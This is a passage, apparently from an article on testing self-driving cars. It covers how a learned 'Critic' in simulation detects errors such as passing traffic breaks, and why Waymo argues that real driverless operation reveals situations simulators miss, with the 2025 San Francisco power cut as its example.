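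Something also has to recognise the car's mistakes. Collisions are easy to detect, but passing a traffic break or entering an empty closed lane may not cause one. The Critic can penalise these mistakes only if it has learned what a traffic break is for, which is the knowledge the car lacked. An engineer can supply that knowledge once somebody has noticed the problem.

Waymo doesn't claim that simulation is enough. It argued in its August post that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals new situations that simulators and human drivers might "unconsciously smooth over". The San Francisco power cut of 2025 is a good example. If engineers had turned off every traffic light in a simulated city filled with human-like drivers, those drivers would have taken turns at the junctions. The simulation would not have shown driverless cars stopped in the middle of junctions unless someone had thought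 to fill the streets with other robotaxis.
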